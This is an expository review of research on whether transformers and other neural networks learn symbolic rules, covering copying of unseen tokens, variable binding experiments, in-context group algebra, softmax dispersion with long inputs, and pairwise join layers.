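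The theorem assumes that the embedding dimension grows while the number of tokens stays fixed. Language models usually have far more tokens than embedding dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its training tokens could span the whole embedding space. The theorem therefore does not show that such a model would fail to copy a new token.

### One extra number for matching and one for fetching

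Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose two small changes to each attention head. Both use the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

The first change adds aI to the product of the query and key matrices, where a is a single number set by training. Before the division by √d, the score for positions i and j becomes

qᵢ · kⱼ + a(xᵢ · xⱼ)

The added term is the plain dot product of the two states. When a is positive, this term helps with matching because the head gives identical tokens a higher score, even if its learned query and key matrices have never processed them.

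The second change adds bI to the product of the value and output matrices, where b is another trained number. The head then also passes on the states it attends to, multiplied by b, which helps with fetching. In the four-token example, adding bI raises every diagonal entry by the same amount, including D's. Training on A, B and C can therefore teach the network to copy D. The number b works much like the single connection in Marcus's number-copying network. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that with b, the error on an unseen token does fall at the start of training.

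In the experiments, these changes reduced the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also helped slightly with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on two collections of Wikipedia articles, with and without the extra numbers, of which there were 288. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better):

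| Text | Standard GPT-2 | With a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext2 | 64.00 | 60.46 |
| Wikitext103 | 16.83 | 16.40 |

The improvement is about 6% on the first collection and 3% on the second. Predicting encyclopedia text requires much more than matching and copying, so it is unsurprising that the gain is smaller than on template tasks.

### Unseen tokens that become alike

The theorem about number labels assumes that each token's embedding stays at its own random starting value. Embeddings normally change during training, and *To See the Unseen* (2026) finds that this makes the vectors for unseen tokens collapse until they are nearly the same. The paper proves that this collapse is inevitable under a common training method that uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and layer normalisation, which rescales the states. Weight decay gradually removes the random differences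 between unseen tokens, and no training example restores them.

If C and D have nearly the same embedding, CDC and CCC have nearly the same relation matrix. A network might therefore handle one unseen variable name correctly but confuse two of them with each other. The paper reports that transformers can reason reliably with new symbols if the architecture makes copying easy, the training data contains many different symbols, and the embeddings are frozen or periodically reset so that they stay distinct. The first two conditions correspond to the added b and the diversity ρ in the work of Boix-Adserà and colleagues.

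### When tokens give away the answer

In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) described an earlier experiment on T5, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. They trained it further on four tasks with artificial tokens: copying or reversing a string, telling copies from reversals, detecting palindromes and detecting repetitions. In one test, they trained T5 on one vocabulary and then had it apply the rule to another.

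In a harder test, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues gave each class of strings its own vocabulary during training and swapped the vocabularies afterwards. For example, palindromes might contain only tokens from one list in training and only tokens from the other in the test. A model that classified strings by their vocabulary would get every answer wrong. T5 did much worse on this test than on the one with a new vocabulary. When swapped examples made up between 1% and 10% of the training data, T5 learned the other tasks but still failed to detect repetitions. This is evidence that T5 tends to rely on particular tokens when those tokens predict the answer.

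T5 generalised better when it had to write out a string than when it had to classify one. In the theorems about templates, producing a new symbol is instead the harder case. But those theorems concern networks that start from random weights, and T5 may already have learned to copy during its earlier training on text.

### Tokens with no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed the connection between tokens and meanings altogether. They trained a transformer with four layers on sequences of facts from groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation such as addition on a clock face. On a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, the sum of 2 and 2 is 1. A short sequence might look like this:

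```
kk=p, dk=k, pk=d, dp=p, pp=
```

Here d stands for 0, k for 1 and p for 2, so the answer is k. In the next sequence, k might stand for 0 or belong to a different group. All the groups shared the same 16 letters, which were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model had to work out how the letters were related from the facts. Full sequences contained 200 facts and could mix several groups.

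The model reached 99.4% accuracy on questions whose answer had not appeared earlier in the sequence with the two letters in either order. It did about as well on three eight-element groups absent from training as on groups of the same size that it had trained on.

Todd and colleagues found three mechanisms beyond copying a repeated fact:

- **Commutative copying.** For the question *kp=*, the model finds *pk=d* and copies d. A single head does most of this work. In some groups, however, order matters and the copied answer can be wrong. On sequences from these groups where only the swapped fact was available, the head most strongly favoured the correct letter only 32.5% of the time.
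- **Identity recognition.** The identity is the element that leaves others unchanged, like 0 in addition. For *dp=*, one head raises the scores of both d and p. Another lowers the score of d, because *dk=k* shows that d is the identity, so p wins. The researchers could induce this behaviour on other questions. They shifted the model's state towards its usual state for identity questions and inserted a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity. The model then answered with the right letter 96.1% of the time.
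- **Closure-based cancellation.** The model collects the letters that belong to the same group and eliminates those that cannot be the answer. For *pp=*, the candidates are d, k and p. Combining p with different letters must give different results, so *pk=d* rules out d and *dp=p* rules out p, which leaves k. When the researchers replaced only the part of the state that encodes the candidates, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of tests.

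Identity recognition could solve about 29% of the questions that copying could not, and cancellation another 39%. The model did much worse when it had to chain facts together, with 60% accuracy given 50 facts and 40% given 200.

Tests on other structures support this account. In a quasigroup, cancellation works, but chaining facts may not, and there may be no identity. When copying was impossible, the model answered at most half of the quasigroup questions correctly, but its accuracy reached 100% when cancellation left only one possible answer. In a magma, the table of results is arbitrary, so the known facts do not determine the missing one, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

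These mechanisms treat letters much as algebra treats variables. The same letter can be the identity in one sequence and an ordinary element in the next, and the model responds to the letter's role in each sequence. But all 16 letters appeared throughout training in many different roles, so the experiment tests new meanings for familiar tokens and does not answer Marcus's question about unseen ones.

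### New words, familiar tokens

Large language models rarely encounter a token that was absent from training. Before training, developers fix a vocabulary of words, parts of words and single characters or bytes, from which the model can build any text. A new word such as *blicket* might become *bl*, *ick* and *et*, each of which occurs in many other words. In Marcus's terms, the word lies within the training space because it combines familiar features in a new way. To complete "a blicket is a", the model has to copy three familiar tokens in order, which induction heads can do. Tokens that developers add after training are among the exceptions, as are a few that hardly ever occur in the training text.

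Any physical system can represent only a limited number of symbols. Marcus points out that a program restricted to numbers up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1, and that people have finite resources too. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues therefore distinguish a rule from the range of inputs it can receive. Unlike "map a to a and b to b", the rule "map any input to itself" doesn't refer to particular symbols, even in a system that recognises only a and b.

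In a model with a fixed vocabulary, copying each token through its own learned association can give the same answers to every possible input as copying all tokens through one shared operation. Researchers therefore have to examine how the model copies tokens to tell which it uses. GPT-2 shows some evidence of a shared operation. Boix-Adserà and colleagues observe that after training on ordinary text, several of its heads have weight products with unusually large numbers on the diagonal, similar to an added aI or bI. The trained GPT-2 also learned to tell ABA from ABB better than a version with random starting weights. They suggest that the large diagonals may be the reason, but they did not test this by removing them.

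## Do these mechanisms come from the architecture or from the training data?

GPT-2 developed its large diagonals during training, so its data must have contributed to them. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on a short version of the ABA task to separate the effects of data and architecture. They varied the training data, then removed features of the transformer one at a time. Varied data made a large difference. None of the removed features was essential, and even a network with no attention learned the task.

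### The task and the role-vector swap

Each prompt has one complete example and the first two tokens of another:

```
iac ilege iac    ks ixe   → ks
iac ilege ilege  ks ixe   → ixe
```

Every prompt uses four different tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The standard model has the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

Three heads in an early layer of the trained model behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in large language models in where they attended and what they encoded. The model then gradually rearranged the state at the last position instead of using symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Early layers stored *ks* and *ixe* there according to their roles, and later layers moved the right one into the part of the state that determines the output.

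Li and Webb found evidence for this with a linear probe. They trained it on ABA prompts to detect which of two tokens was the answer, then tested it on ABB prompts. In the first five layers, the probe always picked the token in role A, which is wrong for ABB. From the eighth layer onward, it always picked the correct answer.

Their main measure comes from an intervention on the third token. They averaged the model's state there over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same tokens, which gives e_B. To swap the role in an ABA prompt, they changed the state z at the third token to

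z − e_A + e_B

and did this at every layer, with separate averages for each. For example, if e_A is (2, 5) and e_B is (2, 1), the state (9, 6) becomes (9, 2). The first number, which does not differ between the rules, stays the same. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires, here *ixe* instead of *ks*.

### The effect of varied data

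The flip rate rose with each kind of variety in the training data:

| What varied | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The result for 200 prompts is weak evidence about mechanisms, because those models memorised their training prompts and failed on new ones. A model that cannot solve the task is unlikely to give the right answer for the opposite rule. Also, 200 prompts can contain at most 800 of the vocabulary's 10,000 tokens, so most tokens in the test prompts were new to the models.

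Vocabulary size is a better test, because a model trained with a 100-token vocabulary solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%. A small vocabulary may make it easier to learn examples individually. With 50 tokens, there are only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible example lines, so each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. With 500 tokens, each line appears about four times, and with 10,000 tokens, most lines never appear.

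Li and Webb took these measurements when accuracy first reached 95%. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply later in training. They conclude that the models began with a solution based on simple statistics and then replaced it with a symbolic one. However, a low flip rate does not prove that a model lacks an abstract rule, because the model could compare the first three tokens at the last position without storing the result at the third token, where the swap takes place.

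Network size also mattered. On a vocabulary of 50, the standard model had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that this model was too small to learn the statistical solution.

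A difference in pattern length complicates the comparison of two rules with ten. The two rules were the three-item patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-item patterns such as ABCBA.

In the last test, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. If this holds for every token, a model can tell the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it to anything. Li and Webb then swapped the two groups of tokens. Models trained this way on 100 tokens did well on ordinary prompts but failed on the swapped ones. Models with a much larger vocabulary did well on both. Learning one comparison may be easier than learning the roles of thousands of tokens separately, even when both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

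### Removing parts of the transformer

For the tests of architecture, every network trained on five million prompts with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| Small network instead of the dot product | About 90% |
| Different feedforward weights at each position | 100% |
| No attention | 100% |

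Using one matrix makes each token's key identical to its value, so the pointer and its content are the same vector. That vector can still keep the two partly separate. Suppose one number in it is 3 for a certain role, and another is 0.1c, where c, between −1 and 1, encodes the content. The dot product of two such vectors is 9 + 0.01cc′, which depends almost entirely on the role. The output matrix W_O can then discard the 3 and multiply the other number by ten to recover c.

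The ABA task is also an easy case for identical queries and keys. It requires the model to detect sameness, which is one of the relations that a single shared map can represent. Other tasks are harder. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained small transformers to transform lists of digits, with these average accuracies:

| Maps that are identical | Reverse the list | Swap its halves | Copy it |
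|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 52.4% | 99.1% |
| Keys and values | 51.0% | 51.1% | 99.4% |
| Queries and keys | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.4% |
| All three | 29.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% |

Reversing a list or swapping its halves requires most positions to get a digit from another position. Kayyam and colleagues observe that when queries and keys are identical, each token attends strongly to itself, which is harmless only for copying. The models were trained for only two passes through the data, so the differences may reflect how quickly they learned rather than what they could eventually learn. In language models with 300 million parameters, making keys and values identical raised perplexity by only 3.1%, so ordinary language modelling seems to gain only a little from keeping them separate.

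The small network that replaced the dot product still gave every pair of tokens a graded score, and softmax still turned the scores into weights. The experiment therefore shows that the comparison need not be a dot product, but not that a transformer can do without comparing tokens. The flip rate also varied more between runs than it did for the other networks. Li and Webb used a higher learning rate and larger batches for this version, so its lower average flip rate may have causes other than the replacement.

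The network without attention has neither feature. It joins the embeddings of all the tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers and passes it through four feedforward blocks. All five training runs reached a flip rate of 100%. The network needed about 40,000 steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer, and Li and Webb conclude that the transformer learns somewhat more efficiently.

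However, counting steps favours the transformer, because each of its steps takes much more arithmetic. It applies about 85 million weights at each of five positions, while the other network applies about 17 million weights once per prompt. The transformer therefore does about 25 times as much arithmetic on each prompt, and more in total even with half the steps. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared networks by total arithmetic and also found that feedforward networks can be more efficient. On a task that involved finding which of five points on a circle was closest to another point, feedforward networks learned with less computation than transformers and coped better when the circle changed size. But neither type of network did well when trained on points in clockwise order and then given shuffled points.

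### Linking entities to attributes

Li and Webb repeated the main comparisons on a task that requires binding:

```
Alice friendly Bob tall Bob   → tall
```

The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in place of these words. To swap the binding, the researchers subtracted the average state for questions about one pair and added the average state for questions about the other. They computed these averages from half of the entities and tested them on the rest. The flip rate was 100% in both the standard transformer and a network without attention.

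Varied training data again mattered. The transformer's flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and near 100% with the larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute during training.

The flips show that the code does not depend on particular entities. Li and Webb interpret the swapped vectors as the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models, but the vectors could instead encode fixed positions in the input. The attribute of the first pair is always the second token of the prompt, and the attribute of the second pair is always the fourth, so a vector that meant "answer with the fourth token" would produce the same flips.

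### A variable or a code for the rule?

The ABA experiment is similarly ambiguous. The third token has role A in every ABA prompt and role B in every ABB prompt, so the difference between e_A and e_B could represent either that token's role or the rule for the whole prompt. If it represents the rule, it would resemble the function vectors that Wessel used to make a language model follow ABA or ABB.

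The same vector works on many prompts, so either code would have to be independent of particular tokens. A network that memorised a separate response for each token would not behave this way. The swap may also push the state further than a natural change of rule would, because it adds a vector at every layer and the residual stream carries the earlier additions forward.

The model must be able to attach a variable to *ks* and then use it to fetch *ks*, not just use it to identify the rule. The probe at the transformer's last position provides some evidence for this, because early layers stored the two tokens by role under both rules. Li and Webb report no similar analysis of the network without attention, and they say it is an open question how that network implements the task. They also had to add the vector to that network's entire state, which combines all positions, so the flips cannot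 be traced to the third token.

A network without attention could solve the task with a simple switch: if the first and third tokens match, output the fourth token, and otherwise output the fifth. The switch works for any token, so it has some features of variable binding, but its variables are fixed places in the input. Using the same vector in another task, such as naming the token that occurs twice, could test for a more general variable.

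### Why the theorem does not rule this out

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols, yet Li and Webb's network without attention is fully connected and succeeds. The results are compatible because Li and Webb don't mention withholding any tokens from training. Their prompts draw on the whole vocabulary, so each of the 10,000 tokens appears in about 2,000 of the five million training prompts. They say that test prompts use "fresh tokens", which appears to mean a new random draw. The test is therefore whether the network can handle new combinations of familiar tokens, which the theorem does not cover.

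The networks also receive their input differently. The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues works because each token has its own input unit in each position, so exchanging the untrained units for C and D in the second position turns CC into CD. The network without attention looks up every token in one table of embeddings. If C has the vector u and D has the vector v, CC becomes (u, u) and CD becomes (u, v). Exchanging C and D in the table turns CC into DD, which is still a pair of identical tokens, so the proof no longer works.

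Tong and Pehlevan trained a feedforward network with an embedding table but no attention to tell identical pairs of symbols from different ones. They trained it on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. It did substantially better than chance on these unseen symbols once there were more than about 512 symbols in total, and it was nearly perfect with more than about 4,096.

Far fewer symbols can be enough. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, the same two researchers estimate a feedforward network's accuracy on unseen symbols when training substantially changes its internal features:

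accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Here L is the number of symbols in training and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, regardless of vector length, and simulations agreed with it closely. If training barely changes the features, the number of symbols needed may grow with the square of the vector length. A network's training settings can therefore matter as much as its architecture or data.

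In both studies, the network only had to classify two symbols as the same or different. The ABA task also requires it to output one of the tokens, which is the harder part when the tokens are unseen. Li and Webb did not test whether a network without attention can do this.

### Longer inputs

The network without attention accepts at most 16 tokens and has different weights for each position, so what it learns about a token in the third position does not automatically carry over to the same token in the seventh. A transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position, so a head can find a match at any distance.

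The difference mattered in another experiment by Tong and Pehlevan. Each example in the input was a pair of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule and apply it to a new number. In most tests, the first member of each pair was actually a list of eight numbers. Feedforward networks failed to learn the task when the input had more than 26 examples, while transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy. So did the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention but reuses some of its weights across positions. The advantage on longer inputs may therefore come from reusing weights, at least when the length is fixed.

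### Different data, same transformer

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) changed how a transformer binds information without changing its architecture. They first observed that the language model Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% on a text-only task, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a version that its developers also trained on images, scored 76.0%.

To find the cause, they trained a 12-layer transformer on a small task that exists in two forms. The text form looks like this:

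```
red circle, green triangle
circle is item 4, triangle is item 7
red?   → item 4
```

In the other form, pictures replace the first line. No training prompt had more than eight objects. A model trained only on text answered perfectly within that limit, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. After further training on pictures and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it averaged 69.5% on the longer text lists.

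Activation patching showed that the two models bound the objects differently. The model trained only on text relied almost entirely on position. It matched red with the circle because red came first in the list and so did the circle. The model trained on pictures usually copied the colour into the hidden state at the shape, or used the shape to find the item. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that training on pictures discourages the positional method because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image.

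Pictures also take up many more tokens than short lists, so the model might have benefited from longer inputs. The researchers tested this by training the text model with extra tokens that it could not attend to. Its accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, so longer inputs account for much of the gain but not all. Combining pictures with the extra tokens gave 83.6%.

The Qwen models showed a similar shift. In Qwen3, the symbolic signal was 1.8 times as strong as the positional one without image training and 2.5 times as strong with it. In the two earlier generations, the ratio rose by only about 0.1. The models in each pair may differ in other ways too, so the results from the small transformer are better evidence that the data caused the change.

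Buzeta and colleagues use the term "symbolic binding" for the mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call lexical. This mechanism generalises better to long lists than counting positions does, but it is not more abstract.

### The number of layers

Some architectural features do appear to be necessary. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä trained small transformers on eight-item patterns with three variables, such as ABCABCAB. Each input repeated one pattern four times with different digits:

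```
12312312 45645645 78978978 15915915
```

The researchers generated 1,806 patterns and withheld a fifth of them for testing. To predict the last digit, the model had to infer a new pattern from the earlier lines. All five runs with three layers reached at least 98% accuracy. With two layers, four of five runs reached at least 96%, and the other reached only 60%. Single-layer models failed, although they had eight heads and could still list the digits in each line.

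A single layer computes all its attention scores before any of its heads produces output, so it cannot first identify the pattern and then use it to determine where those heads attend. Similarly, each step in following a chain of variables in a program may require information from an earlier layer.

Al-Saeedi and Härmä found heads that attended from an item in a later line to the corresponding next item in the first line. They call these abstraction heads, but their evidence comes only from attention patterns, without interventions. Because every line has the same length, a head could find these items by distance. When the input listed the digits for each line before the patterns, all the two-layer models solved the task, some without such a head.

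### Necessary, helpful or neither?

A network does not need dot-product comparison or separate keys and values to handle short inputs of fixed length. The network without attention shows this, whether or not its solution counts as symbolic. This also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that different types of network develop similar internal structure.

Both features can still help. CoRelNet and the Emergent Symbol Binding Network learned abstract rules from far less varied data than ordinary networks need, but they also restricted the information passed to later stages, and standard attention does not. There is only weak evidence that dot products make an ordinary transformer more efficient, because the comparison with the network without attention depends on whether one counts steps or arithmetic operations. Separating keys from values has been measured to improve language modelling slightly,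 and separating queries from keys helps when a token has to attend to tokens unlike itself.

Varied data has a more consistent effect, since it makes memorisation and other shortcuts less useful. But varied data alone does not determine the mechanism, as the small model trained on 50 tokens and the failures of single-layer transformers show. None of Li and Webb's small models developed symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads, so the experiments do not show what produces them. Li and Webb suspect that these heads require more rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. To test the role of attention in the full three-stage mechanism, researchers would need to find a task that produces all three kinds of head in a standard transformer, then repeat the same removals.

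## Does graded matching fail as problems grow?

A symbol lookup returns one value, whereas softmax leaves some weight on every wrong item. Many weak matches, such as the old values of a reassigned variable, can together outweigh a strong one. The objection is that a graded match that works like a symbol lookup in a short text may therefore fail in a long one.

### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose the right item scores 5 points more than each of the others. Since e⁵ is about 148, it gets 148 times as much weight as any single wrong item, but not 148 times as much as all of them together:

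| Items | Weight on the right item |
|---|---|
| 16 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

With a lead of Δ among n items, the right item's weight is

a = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

For this weight to reach a share p, e^Δ must be at least (n − 1) · p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms gives the lead required:

Δ ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln(p/(1 − p))

Only the first term depends on the number of items. To hold half the weight, the right item needs a lead of 6.9 among 1,000 items, 9.2 among 10,000 and 13.8 among a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of items adds only 2.3 points to the required lead, but a head whose lead stays the same will eventually give the right item less than half the weight.

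### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that under certain conditions the lead cannot keep up. Their lemma uses a temperature θ, a number that divides the scores before softmax. A lower temperature concentrates the weights, and at zero all the weight goes to the highest score. The lemma assumes that θ is fixed above zero and that every score lies between two constants, m and M, however many items there are. With δ = M − m, each weight then satisfies

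(1/n) · e^(−δ/θ) ≤ aᵢ ≤ (1/n) · e^(δ/θ)

The upper limit holds because the numerator of the softmax is at most e^(M/θ), while each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(m/θ). As n grows, every weight, including the weight on the right item, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is called dispersion.

Another theorem applies the lemma to transformers whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary, whose layers are continuous, and whose heads attend to the whole input. The scores in such a model can't grow without limit, because attention outputs weighted averages, which stay within the range of the values they average, and a continuous layer maps a bounded range to a bounded range.

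How long an input must be before the lemma's effect matters depends on δ, the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two language models on a file of code about 4,000 tokens long. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 across those of Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7. At a temperature of 1, a spread of 5.7 allows one token among 4,000 to receive at most 7% of the weight, while a spread of 14.8 allows more than 99%. A spread of 32.7 could in principle give one token half the weight among more than 100 trillion. The typical head in these models is therefore already too flat to pick out one token in a long file, but a few heads could do so in much longer files.

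Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items. Each item has a priority and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. Accuracy fell as the sets grew:

| Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

The weights also flattened, but a low weight on the right item doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. If the right item among 1,000 gets 13% of the weight and the rest is spread evenly over the ten classes, the right class still gets about 22%, compared with about 9% for each of the others. Something other than dispersion may therefore be contributing to the errors.

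### Three different failures

In *Attention Is Only as Good as Its Witnesses* (retitled *Attention at Absolute Zero* in revision), Mohsenvand (2026) separates three failures and gives each its own task.

The test for dispersion uses the card game SET. Each card has four attributes with three possible values, and three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Given one card, the network must determine whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. A hand-built layer that scores pairs of cards, with its temperature set for tables of 8 cards, was right on only 66.7% of deals with 32 cards, where guessing gives 50%. Going from 8 to 32 cards increases the number of pairs from 28 to 496. When the scores were scaled up with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the same layer made no errors on tables of up to 40 cards.

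Mohsenvand also measured the lead that several hand-built layers needed at different sizes. Estimates based on the total number of candidates were usually too high, because most candidates score far below the right one. Estimates based only on the close competitors were within 0.3 points of the required lead, except for one layer on large inputs. A long text is therefore less of a problem for an attention head if few tokens in the text resemble the target.

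The second failure is that the scores are too coarse to rank close items. In the priority task, priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The top two differ by about 0.06 on average in a set of 16, but by only about 0.0002 in a set of 4,096. If a network added 0.001 to the score of every item in one class, this would rarely matter in training but would often determine which item scores highest among thousands.

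Mohsenvand found offsets of this kind in copies of the softmax network, which did somewhat worse than the original, with 17.6% accuracy at 4,096 items. Picking the highest-scoring item instead of blending raised accuracy only to 36.3%. A simulation given only each network's class offsets predicted this higher accuracy to within half a point on average. So dispersion accounts for part of the failure, but even without it these networks usually rank the wrong item first.

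Another design compares priorities inside the layer. Each item counts the rivals that have a higher priority, and the item with none wins. Ten networks learned to do this with soft counts, in which each rival adds a number between 0 and 1, followed by a softmax over the counts. They were right only 42% of the time at 4,096 items. Mohsenvand then kept the same weights but turned each soft test into a yes or a no, counted exactly and chose the item with the lowest count, which raised accuracy to at least 99.96% at every size and in every network.

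The networks had therefore learned the right rule, but the soft reading obscured it. Their tests let through slightly more rivals for some classes than for others, with differences of 0.0012 to 0.0027 per rival. These differences add at most a few hundredths to a count over 16 items, but 5 to 11 over 4,096, where the best item and the runner-up differ by only 1. The contrast is weaker evidence about ordinary attention than it appears, because the design supplies each pair's comparison as an exact yes or no, so the networks never had to learn from dot products which of two priorities is higher. When a network did have to learn its own scores, reading by best match reached only 36.3%.

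The third failure is error carried from step to step. Mohsenvand trained two kinds of network to answer "is X older than Y?" by chaining facts. One kind passes continuous values from each step to the next, and its accuracy fell to 71% with 256 facts. The other kind rebuilds its state from yes-or-no values at every step and made no errors. The 71% figure comes from a single training run, but the network's mistakes were on long chains, as expected if small errors build up.

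Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a limit on this build-up. If step k adds an error of at most εₖ, and step j multiplies any error it receives by at most Lⱼ, the total error after n steps is at most

Σₖ εₖ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ Lⱼ

For example, suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.0001. If each step also increases the incoming error by half, the total error can reach about 0.66 after 20 steps. If each step instead halves the incoming error, the total never exceeds 0.0002. Approximate steps are therefore dangerous in a chain only when later steps don't shrink their errors.

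### Looking up one item and judging a pair

An attention score compares one query with one key, which is enough to match the third item of an ABA line with the first. The head scores each candidate separately, which Mohsenvand calls a lookup, but the answers to some questions depend on two candidates together. A layer that scores candidates together performs a join.

Suppose the numbers 3, 7, 4 and 6 are on a table, and the question is which two add up to 10. Each number has its own score, and a pair's score is the sum of its members' scores. The right pairs are 3 with 7 and 4 with 6, and two of the wrong pairs are 3 with 4 and 7 with 6. Both groups contain the same four numbers, so their total scores are equal. Whatever scores the numbers have, the right pairs therefore cannot both score higher than both wrong ones. Mohsenvand proves a corresponding result for SET, covering every way of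 scoring single cards and every table of four or more cards.

Many relations between two things depend on a third. Ann is Carl's grandparent if some person is both Ann's child and Carl's parent. Given a list of Ann's children and a list of Carl's parents, a model must still check whether anyone is on both. An ordinary transformer can do this over several layers by first storing each person's relations in that person's state and then looking them up, but the states must hold more as the problem grows. In tasks that require finding a path through a network of points, trained transformers store at each point the set of points reachable from it, and fewer training runs succeed on larger networks.

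In SET, a single join layer passed 90% accuracy after training on 8,192 deals, while a four-layer transformer with over eight times as many parameters needed 524,288. A smaller transformer trained on 221,184 deals still reached 93% when the card in hand had never been in that role during training. So lookups can learn a rule about pairs, but they need many more examples than a join layer does.

Joins also make dispersion worse, because there are more pairs than items. Mohsenvand proves that a graded sum over candidates always distinguishes a match from no match if and only if the lead, after scaling by the temperature, is at least the logarithm of the number of candidates. A thousand items form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the required scaled lead doubles from 6.9 to 13.8.

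Joins helped little on ordinary text. Adding joins over the previous 16 tokens to a language model with 51 million parameters reduced its prediction loss by 0.011 per token, compared with 0.026 from adding two ordinary layers instead. Mohsenvand tested only one model size and one short window, so joins may help more over long texts.

### The argument from exactness

Dispersion concerns one function, softmax. A more general argument would apply to graded matching of any kind, and it can be reconstructed from *Exactness at Inference*:

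1. A system is reliably correct outside its training data only if the representation it uses has the same structure as the process that produced the data.
2. A network fitted to data only approximates that process, in the region the data cover.
3. Any output that depends on a fitted component inherits that component's limits.
4. Therefore fitted networks fail outside their training data.

Rocha and colleagues illustrate it with networks fitted to x² between −3 and 3. A common type of network builds its output from straight pieces, so beyond 3 it continues along a line close to 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, however well it fitted the curve in training. The formula x² remains correct beyond 3 because it applies the same operation to every input.

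They state that the first premise is not a theorem. It is most convincing when the output is a quantity, because any error in the calculation then appears in the answer. A lookup instead picks an item, and it can pick the right one even when its scores are inaccurate. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 rank two items correctly even if each is off by 0.2. Mohsenvand's law extends this to whole inputs. With a large enough lead, a threshold on a graded sum gives the right yes or no every time, up to a known number of candidates.

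Rocha and colleagues accept that continuous computation can be exact. Multiplying and adding given probabilities yields the exact probability of an outcome, although all the values lie between 0 and 1. But they think logical rules meet the criterion only at zero temperature, unless graded similarity itself produced the data. That is hard to reconcile with Mohsenvand's law. If a thresholded sum is right on every input up to some size, either it counts as exact, so graded matching can be exact within that size, or exactness is not necessary for correct answers there.

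The second premise has clear exceptions, and Rocha and colleagues give some of them. A network built from straight pieces can learn the function |x| and continue it indefinitely with almost no error, provided the training range includes the corner at 0. Rocha and colleagues see the Emergent Symbol Binding Network's success with new pictures as support for their view, because its designers built in the separation between the rule and the pictures.

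Mohsenvand's tests on family relations are a harder case for this premise. A frozen language model read sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and a small network learned from yes-or-no answers whether one person is another's ancestor. Training used at most 16 statements. Across this task and the "older than" task, the network learned the rule in 23 of 28 training runs, and Mohsenvand proved that all 23 of those networks answer correctly on inputs of any size. The proofs assume that the language model has read the sentences correctly, that nobody is their own ancestor, and that each statement and question names two different people.

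Such a proof is possible because each network keeps only yes-or-no values between steps, so a finite table can describe its behaviour. One check of the table shows that no input produces a false yes, and another shows that a chain of any length produces a yes in time. These networks are counterexamples to the claim that fitting to data can only produce an approximation. They are not counterexamples to the first premise, because their answers come from computing the rule exactly. The designer also built in the yes-or-no tests, although training determined what they test for.

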